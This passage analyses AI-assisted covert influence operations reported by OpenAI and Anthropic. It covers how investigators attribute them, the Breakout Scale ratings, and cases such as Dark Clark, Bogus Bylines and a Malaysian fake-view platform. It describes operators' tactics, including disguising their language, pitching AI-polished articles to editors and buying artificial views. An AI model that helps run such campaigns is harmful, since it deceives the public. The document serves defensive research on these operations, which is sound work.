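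The Russian origin is harder to check from outside. The operators prompted in Russian, used VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove signs of their language. An article on the website also called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", from the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. That is good evidence of a Slavic-language draft, but it doesn't show that the author was in Russia, since Israel has many Russian speakers. Şimşek (2026), in *Russia's AI disinformation campaign linked to Israel-based think tank*, cites a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel that online evidence connects the institute to Dor Moriah, a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian roots. OpenAI may also have based its "very likely" on connection data that it did not publish.

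It is even less clear who directed the operation. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences, but said it could not determine how they, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. These people might be organisers, or might know as little as Dark Clark's local employees apparently did. Der Spiegel reported alleged ties between Dor Moriah and the Russian foreign ministry. Neither the charity nor the institute answered the magazine's questions.

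According to Šlerka, the French newspaper Le Monde found a possible origin for the idea in a nearly identical plan among files leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow marketing firm under US and EU sanctions for influence operations. Šlerka obtained the full document, which proposes an institute in Israel, founded by Israeli citizens with political science degrees, that would give Western media a respectable source for Russian narratives. The document's metadata gives a creation date of 28 December 2024, and the institute's web domain dates from 22 February 2025.

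The resemblance and the timing make the agency worth investigating. But Šlerka found no evidence that the agency runs the institute and no overlap in their technical infrastructure. The agency might have dropped the plan or passed it to another contractor, or a different group might have had the same idea for the same reasons.

The institute published its denial in response to Le Monde. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute called its Israeli base a deliberate choice and said its library of other scholars' work gives "full source attribution". The article credited to Kate Howell contradicts the claim about attribution. Brandt points out that the statement is unsigned and does not address UNICEF's denial. The statement's specific claims are more useful than its general denial, which is weak evidence because an honest institute and a dishonest one would both issue it.

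Meta later disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt reports that Meta also described attempts to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic websites. Meta's account adds evidence that OpenAI did not have, though the two companies' findings are not fully independent.

OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operation used ChatGPT only for posts, replies, logos and summaries of the channels' activity, and OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's website.

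### What confidence wording commits an author to

Neither Anthropic's explanation of how it investigates influence operations nor OpenAI's report on the institute defines the phrases it uses to express certainty, so the table gives their ordinary meanings.

| Wording | Example | What the author is claiming | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High confidence" | The UAE-linked operation's connection to government officials | The evidence is strong, and a reversal would be a surprise | What the evidence is, if the author withholds it |
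| "Very likely" | The Russian origin of the accounts promoting the institute | The claim is much more probable than not | How good the underlying evidence is |
| "Low confidence" | That a contractor, not a Chinese security agency itself, ran an operation against Uyghurs in Syria | This is the best guess available | Whether modest new evidence would change it |
| "Consistent with" | The Kenyan tweets as an entirely domestic operation | Nothing found contradicts the explanation | Whether other explanations fit equally well |
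| "Aligned with" | The Kenyan tweets and the ruling coalition | The content serves that party's interests | Whether the party knew about it |
| "No evidence of direction" | Governments and LKM Company | The author found no sign of orders | Whether orders exist where the author couldn't look |

A stated confidence level covers only the claim it is attached to. In its report on Russian state media, Anthropic had high confidence that users had passed Claude's output to state outlets, which published it. That finding does not identify who had ordered the text. In the Uyghur case, the low confidence applied to whether the operator was a contractor or a state agency, while Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government without that qualification.

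The strength of a claim can also vary within one case study. In the Deadshot case, Anthropic calls the operation "UAE-directed" in the heading and mentions the network's "state-directed nature" in the text, but it expresses "high confidence" only in a link to UAE government officials. That claim is weaker because a link need not involve orders. For the Iranian cases, the wording is weaker in the heading ("state-aligned") than in the text, which places each user within a state institution or working on its behalf.

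"No evidence" is the phrase readers most often read too much into. How much weight it deserves depends on how likely the author was to find evidence if it existed. Suppose, hypothetically, that an investigator starts with a 50% suspicion that a government is paying for a network. If government money would show up in the chat logs only one time in five, finding nothing should lower the suspicion to about 44%. If it would show up nine times in ten, the suspicion should fall to about 9%. For a firm such as LKM, whose staff had no need to tell Claude who was paying, one in five is probably closer.

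### Does sophistication still identify a state?

Anthropic wrote that the sophistication of a cyberattack is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind it. Its cases included a hacktivist, criminals out for money and a state espionage operator, and each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier.

Part of this carries over to influence operations. LKM Company, which produced fluent articles in 20 languages, is an advertising agency. An investigator might once have taken such output as a sign of a government with a staff of translators. One person in Bangladesh used a script to produce a steady supply of fabricated news.

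Sophistication was never as good a clue to who ran an influence operation as it was to who carried out a hack. Breaking into a well-defended network used to require rare skills, but a private firm could always hire writers. The Israeli firm STOIC was already selling political influence in 2024. State-linked operations could also be crude, as Spamouflage's awkward English showed.

Resources that a model can't easily supply are better clues to who is behind an operation. In the Central African Republic, the operation that Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence had a radio station and could place material with the national broadcaster. The Burke Institute apparently had people willing to attend conferences. Such access takes money, contacts or official permission, each of which can leave records. It doesn't prove state involvement, because a rich private client can also pay for people to attend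 conferences.

### A known operator and unknown decisions

Naming LKM Company doesn't show who or what made each decision in the decision table. Anthropic reports that the operator's prompts set the format and length of each article and that the rewriting followed the political angle the operator wanted. It doesn't report whether an employee, code or Claude selected the real news stories to rewrite, and LKM Company could be named in all three cases.

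If LKM had let Claude choose the stories, audiences and publication times, it would have delegated more, but the deployment would still have belonged to the same customer. Investigators identify an operator largely from how somebody set up and paid for the operation, which doesn't change when an AI makes the daily choices.

But delegation can make the operator harder to find. In a case OpenAI named VAGue Focus, the users prompted in Chinese and were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. An agent that works day and night from one instruction file would not show a pattern of working hours, and would leave far less text in its operator's language. If agents also open the fake accounts, as Frenkel and colleagues reported, the model may have invented the names and birthdays on them. Investigators would then have to look for whoever rented the server, paid for the model and wrote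 the instructions. If they can't find that person, they can accurately report that the operator is unknown, but not that the model was the operator.

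## Measuring how many people were reached

"Reach" can mean several things, and an operation may do well on one of them and badly on the rest. The table separates them.

| Quantity | What it counts | Do the developers' reports measure it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Items the operation produced | Usually, from the developer's logs | LKM Company's 8,913 articles |
| Exposure | Times people saw an item | Sometimes, from public view counts | About 2,000 views of a Telegram post on a Sputnik Moldova channel |
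| Authentic engagement | Reactions by real people outside the operation | Sometimes, with doubts about which accounts are real | The weak response to an Iranian operation's comments |
| Pickup | Media, politicians or officials repeating or answering the message | Often, through searches of public sources | A Polish politician's reaction to an event in Peru |
| Change of opinion | People who come to think or act differently | Not in any case described here | None |

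None of these quantities can be calculated from the others. A model can write 1,500 headlines that nobody sees, and a politician can repeat a claim that few people had noticed before. Wanless (2020) wrote in *On Disinformation* that an operation's effects are hard to measure even when there is good evidence of the operation. She added that most of what researchers know comes from social media companies' data, which model developers don't have.

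The Breakout Scale covers pickup and, roughly, exposure, but deliberately leaves out change of opinion.

### The ratings from 2024 to 2026

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. The table below covers 12 of them, along with the 2024 hoax and Anthropic's cases from 2025 and 2026. The October 2025 ratings come from Anvilogic, a security company. They cover the operations OpenAI named Stop News, a Russian one aimed at Africa and the UK, and Nine–emdash Line, a Chinese one about the South China Sea and Hong Kong.

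| Report | Operation | Category | Basis or qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Bad Grammar | One | Telegram comments |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Doppelganger, Spamouflage, International Union of Virtual Media, STOIC | Two | No sign that AI raised authentic engagement |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | The "Russian troll" hoax | Upper end of Three | Other people's posts about the fake error message |
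| Anthropic, April 2025 | Claude bot network | None published | Two platforms, nothing viral |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Sneer Review | Low end of Three | Only if the engagement was authentic |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Stop News, Nine–emdash Line | Two | Limited authentic engagement |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | One | No meaningful spread |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Lower end of Three | Sizeable Telegram channels, few views for typical posts |
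| Anthropic, September 2026 | Central African radio (GTG-04001) | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | LKM Company (GTG-54002) | Two | The network's own sites and accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Malaysian platform (GTG-84005) | Two | Several platforms, no breakout |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russian state media (GTG-24015) | None stated | Established state outlets |
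| Anthropic, September 2026 | Iranian institutions (GTG-34001) | Three | Content on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Bangladesh (GTG-54006) | Three | Matching videos on several channels and platforms |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | MEK-aligned network (GTG-84006) | Two | The network's own media and amplifiers |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Kenya (GTG-54004) | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
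| Anthropic, September 2026 | UAE-linked operation (GTG-84002) | Three | Activity on several platforms |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Dark Clark | Five | A politician's public response |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Four for articles, Two for comments | Almost 100 articles in real outlets |

Twelve of the 20 rated operations are in Category One or Two, leaving out the hoax and counting Bogus Bylines by its articles. The highest ratings come from 2026, but that doesn't show AI has made influence operations more effective, because developers choose which cases to publish and AI had only a small part in the campaigns that gave Dark Clark its rating.

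### Bangladesh and the boundary of Category Three

Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because videos matching its output had appeared on several channels and accounts across social media. In the same case study, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the content reached anyone beyond those accounts. These statements are hard to reconcile under Nimmo's definitions, because Category Three requires several breakouts, and an operation that spreads in one community across several platforms belongs in Category Two.

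The rating depends on who controlled the channels. If the person in Gaibandha ran all of them, the operation was on several platforms without breaking out on any, which makes it Category Two. If strangers found the videos and reposted them, each repost could count as a breakout, and Category Three might be right. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the output, so "Two or Three" would have been a more accurate rating.

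Other cases have the same problem. Anthropic says it placed the UAE-linked operation in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms, but the MEK-aligned network also did, and Anthropic placed it in Category Two. The Iranian institutions' content factory ran paid campaigns on more than 100 channels, some tied to the Revolutionary Guards. A channel owner who takes money to carry a message exposes more people to it, but it is debatable whether that owner is still outside the operation.

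A higher category doesn't always mean a larger audience. One tweet that OpenAI matched to the Rybar-linked group had more than 150,000 views. Under Nimmo's definitions, an operation confined to X couldn't rise above Category Two on such figures alone, while a small-town newspaper article read by a few hundred people could help put an operation in Category Four. A rating is therefore much more useful if the report also gives the view counts and explains which spread it counted as a breakout.

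### Dark Clark: from a school in Peru to the European Parliament

Dark Clark is named after "Mia Clark", the fake persona the Russian operators used to run their sham institute, the Social Research Center. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* describes how the institute hired and paid researchers and published more than 60 articles, many with original research. Its stated subjects included relations between India and Latin America. But OpenAI based its Category Five rating on a campaign that used schools.

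The campaign exploited the reputation of Stepan Bandera, who led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainian nationalists admire him. Many Poles revile him, because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The chain of events ran as follows:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In May 2026, operators emailed schools from an address that imitated Lima's regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Bandera | The operators' internal reports |
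| Some schools complied and sent back photographs | The operators' reports; the Peruvian outlet Extra reported one event |
| Peruvian and Polish media covered the story | OpenAI found the articles |
| A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera | Polish press coverage |

The last two steps are well supported because the coverage is public. The first is weaker, since the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A memo claiming credit for an event in a Peruvian school doesn't prove that its author caused the event. Photographs that no newspaper had published would be better evidence, as would the original email or a conversation with ChatGPT that predated the press coverage. OpenAI seems to have found the link convincing, because it described the story as a Russian fake that had exploited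 and added to tensions between Poles and Ukrainians.

The schools' events were concrete actions, but they are weak evidence for Category Six because the schools were obeying what looked like an official instruction. Nobody had to persuade them of anything about Ukraine. The politician only proposed a ban. Category Six would have been easier to defend if Poland had adopted one because of the story.

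AI played a small part. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to make campaign content. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a story by NPR, reports that generating fake material was a minority of the workload. On the published evidence, people chose Bandera, the schools and the timing. Journalists and a politician then spread the story much further than the operators' own accounts could have. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that it had helped get them caught.

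The operation also circulated forged audio. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which relayed an NBC News report, one recording imitated Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim. The denial is good evidence that the claim had reached officials, but it doesn't show how many residents believed it, because governments sometimes deny a rumour early to stop it from spreading.

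OpenAI did not name a Russian agency as the client, but it noticed that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, the Russian influence network behind the Central African radio case, much more often than about any other Russian organisation. The operators might have worked for Politology, competed with it or admired it, so the questions are only a lead.

### Bogus Bylines: real outlets and ignored comments

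The second operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report originated in Iran and focused on the conflict between Iran and the United States. OpenAI named it Bogus Bylines because it offered articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. It looked like the work of a firm running a campaign for hire, but OpenAI could not identify the firm or its client.

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes how the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission rules and asked what to change. After approving the edits, they asked for an email to pitch the article to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the personas. The level of delegation is one, because people approved the text and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, chose where to send it. Publication also depended on a real editor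 outside the operation, who could have declined the article.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets. That number includes syndicated copies, so the operators may have written far fewer different pieces. The outlets were also very different kinds of publication. NBC News reported that Middle East Monitor, a website based in the UK, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. At the US site Daily Kos, one persona posted in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts beforehand, so a post there is more like a social media post than an article an editor chose to publish.

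The Port St. Joe Star, a newspaper in Florida, is a clearer case of an outlet picking up an article. It received the article through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with material for years. The publisher told the Washington Post that because of this relationship he had not checked the writer's identity. Some outlets later removed the articles, but it is not known how many people had read them.

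The Bogus Bylines operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles two categories higher than the comments, even though the same operators used the same model for both. The most obvious difference is that the articles appeared in publications that already had readers.

Linvill thought that, besides saving the Iranian operators time, AI had given them English that legitimate outlets would accept. He said a similar operation would have struggled with this a few years earlier. That is plausible, but a good human translator could have done the same work, and no one has tested whether editors would have rejected the unpolished drafts.

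OpenAI also found that, among the 30 operations it examined, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is partly because the scale defines Category Four by entry into mainstream media, so an operation that gets an article printed will outrank one that doesn't, even if fewer people see it. Comparing reader numbers for the articles with view counts for the fake accounts would be a fairer test.

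### Results inflated for superiors and customers

Dark Clark's operators inflated their results by claiming credit for events they hadn't caused. The internal reports in Bogus Bylines inflated results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

Suppose an operator places ten articles on a website with 500,000 monthly visitors and reports an audience of 5 million. This total counts each visitor ten times, and most of them probably opened none of the articles. The article and visitor counts could both be accurate, so a superior who checked them would find nothing wrong.

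How to treat an inflated report also depends on the kind of claim it makes. Investigators can search for a claimed event or article and sometimes confirm it, so it's best to keep these claims as leads. It's best to give a made-up audience figure no weight, because investigators can't correct it without the publication's own traffic data.

Operators can also fake their audience. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to the Malaysian platform as a "military-grade" political tool. It used Claude to build the dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts and for a scheme that targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. In one dashboard, users could set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The request was made to support him, but it doesn't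 show that he or his office knew about it.

One million views would average 1,000 per fake account. If a politician's posts then showed 1,050,000 views, an outsider could not tell from the total that 50,000 came from real people. The dashboards recorded likes and views in the millions for one senior official, but those figures came from the operator's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. Even if accurate, they would measure the company's output for its customer. Bought views might still attract real ones by making a post look popular, but Anthropic found no breakout into authentic communities.

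The platform had little other media presence. The domain for its fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, dated only from 10 May 2026, and a linked YouTube channel had published one video. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

### Radio and state media: audiences that already existed

In the Central African Republic, the Russian-speaking user's material aired daily on Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded in 2017. The user's group also got its material onto the national broadcaster, partly by offering places on a Russian state training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. Listeners heard the material as ordinary Central African programming.

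Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, and listeners almost certainly heard some of the material. But an FM broadcast leaves no record of who listened, and Anthropic gives no audience figures. The case also fits the scale awkwardly, because Nimmo's categories track a message as outsiders pick it up, and the operation's sponsors had founded this station. The local news outlets and the national broadcaster are better evidence of breakout than the daily FM programmes.

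It is also unclear how much of the audience to credit to Claude. The station had existed for years before this user prompted a model, and would presumably have broadcast something similar without one. Claude may have made the scripts cheaper to produce or more frequent, but an investigator would need to know whether more people listened afterwards to show that it increased reach.

Anthropic removed four accounts whose users prepared material for Russian state media outlets, including RT, Sputnik and the news agency RIA Novosti. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news and polling into Russian-language articles. A contractor wrote in Spanish for Latin American audiences. An employee of a state-owned outlet prepared captions, tickers and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and in at least one confirmed case the material aired.

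Anthropic could measure very little of the audience. The Telegram post had about 2,000 views, but Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' output involved Claude. Crediting Claude with RT's whole audience because it wrote one caption would repeat the mistake of the hypothetical operator who counted a website's visitors.

Counting republications can mislead too. The Moldovan material passed through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, so each version seemed to confirm the others. If ten connected sites carry the same claim, an investigator might count ten pickups when a single editorial network decided to publish it. Before treating a republication as breakout, an investigator has to establish whether the second outlet was independent of the first.

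### Slow relationships and missing evidence

Some operations don't need a large audience. A persona that spends six months befriending twenty civil servants could affect a decision without producing a popular post, yet it would rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale. Anthropic raised this objection in 2025 after finding the Claude bot network.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* builds on this objection to propose an alternative framework, which would take into account conversations between individuals and AI, how far fake personas become part of a community, and "information inherent to models". Such information presumably includes false claims that a chatbot learned from its training data and repeats, which could mislead people who never saw the operation's posts.

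No one has shown that the slow operations worked. The bot network may never have received a reply, and there is no evidence that the MEK-aligned network's Telegram conversations changed anyone's views or got anyone to do what the network wanted.

The scale does miss relationships, but that doesn't mean a better scale would find hidden success. Investigators could look for evidence of relationships by counting how many people wrote back, how many were still in touch a month later, and how many did something the persona asked, such as joining a group or passing on a document. When an agent conducts the conversation, the developer's logs may contain both sides of it, so such figures may be missing partly because of what developers have chosen to count and publish.

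### Evidence of changed opinions

Direct evidence on AI's effect in a real operation is scarce. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that began using generative AI to produce its articles. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, participants found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

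The study's evidence about production comes from a real operation, but the researchers tested persuasion by recruiting people and giving them articles to read. The results show that the site could increase its output without becoming less convincing, but not how many people visited it by choice or changed their minds afterwards. The increase coincided with the adoption of AI, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it, because the site's managers may have changed other things at the same time.

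Laboratory persuasion studies in general can't measure reach, because the researchers supply the audience. Suppose an article persuades 5% of the people who read it to the end. It would change 10 minds with 200 such readers and 10,000 with 200,000. Most operations in the ratings table seem to have had closer to 200 such readers than 200,000. People scrolling through a feed are also less attentive than study participants, and they may see a rebuttal a minute later.

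The best field evidence on whether influence operations change opinions predates language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, Nature Communications) compared Americans' exposure to the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts in 2016 with changes in their survey answers. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

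Nimmo had placed that operation at the top of the Breakout Scale for late 2016. His rating is compatible with the survey results, because the operation could become famous and provoke a political response without changing the views of people who saw its tweets. But the survey study covered only Twitter and would have missed effects that came through news coverage or a politician's decision. It is good evidence against a large direct effect on voters and much weaker evidence against indirect effects.

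To measure an operation's effect on opinion, a developer would need to compare people who had seen its material with similar people who hadn't. Syndication could create such groups by accident if some local newspapers printed an article by a fake author and comparable papers didn't. The developer would still need a survey from before publication, and hardly anyone surveys a small town's views on a subject like Iran.

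### How early disruption lowers the figures

Low reach may mean that detection worked, as Anthropic says of its September 2026 cases. An operation that needed six months to gain a following but lost its accounts after two would look like a failure, and nobody could know how many people it would have reached had it continued.

Disruption doesn't explain every low figure. Anthropic says it stopped LKM Company's network early, before it could build an authentic audience, but the network had at least four months to find readers. Most of its fake commenting accounts date from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards. The network seems to have found few readers in that time, which is reasonable evidence that the method was failing even without disruption.

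Malaysia Pulse's small audience is easier to excuse. Its domain was less than four months old when the period covered by the report ended, so the audience size is weak evidence of what the site could have achieved. Takedown reports would be easier to interpret if they listed the dates of an operation's first post and removal alongside its category.

### Has more delegation gone with more reach?

In the published cases, the operations with the widest reach left few decisions to a model. The table shows how much each one delegated to a model, alongside its rating.

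| Operation | Level of delegation, on the published evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Zero for most campaigns, one where ChatGPT wrote the material | Five |
| Central African radio | One; Claude also gave advice on staff | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | One | Four |
| Bangladesh | One | Three, or perhaps Two |
| MEK-aligned network, conversations | One to three | Two |
| Claude bot network, 2025 | At least two | None published; the evidence fits Two |
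| Kenya | One | One |

The evidence is far too thin to conclude that delegating more to AI reduces reach. Only two of these operations may have delegated more than the wording, and both have low ratings. But low ratings are common. If the bot network counts as Category Two, 13 of the 21 operations (the 20 rated ones and the bot network) are in Category Two or below. Two operations picked at random from these 21 would both have such low ratings about 37% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance.

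The operations also differ in ways that probably matter more, such as whether they already had an audience. The Central African operators had a radio station, while the bot network had to start with fake accounts. A small firm with no audience may be more inclined to let a model choose whom to approach than a group that already has one. Delegation and low reach would then occur together even if neither caused the other. The ratings can't correct for this, and in several cases the level of delegation is uncertain.

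A better comparison would follow one operator on one platform before and after it handed its engagement decisions to a model. If the accounts, subjects and posting volume stayed roughly the same, a change in replies from real people would be some evidence of the effect of the model's decisions. X or Facebook could supply the replies and the model's developer could date the handover, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.
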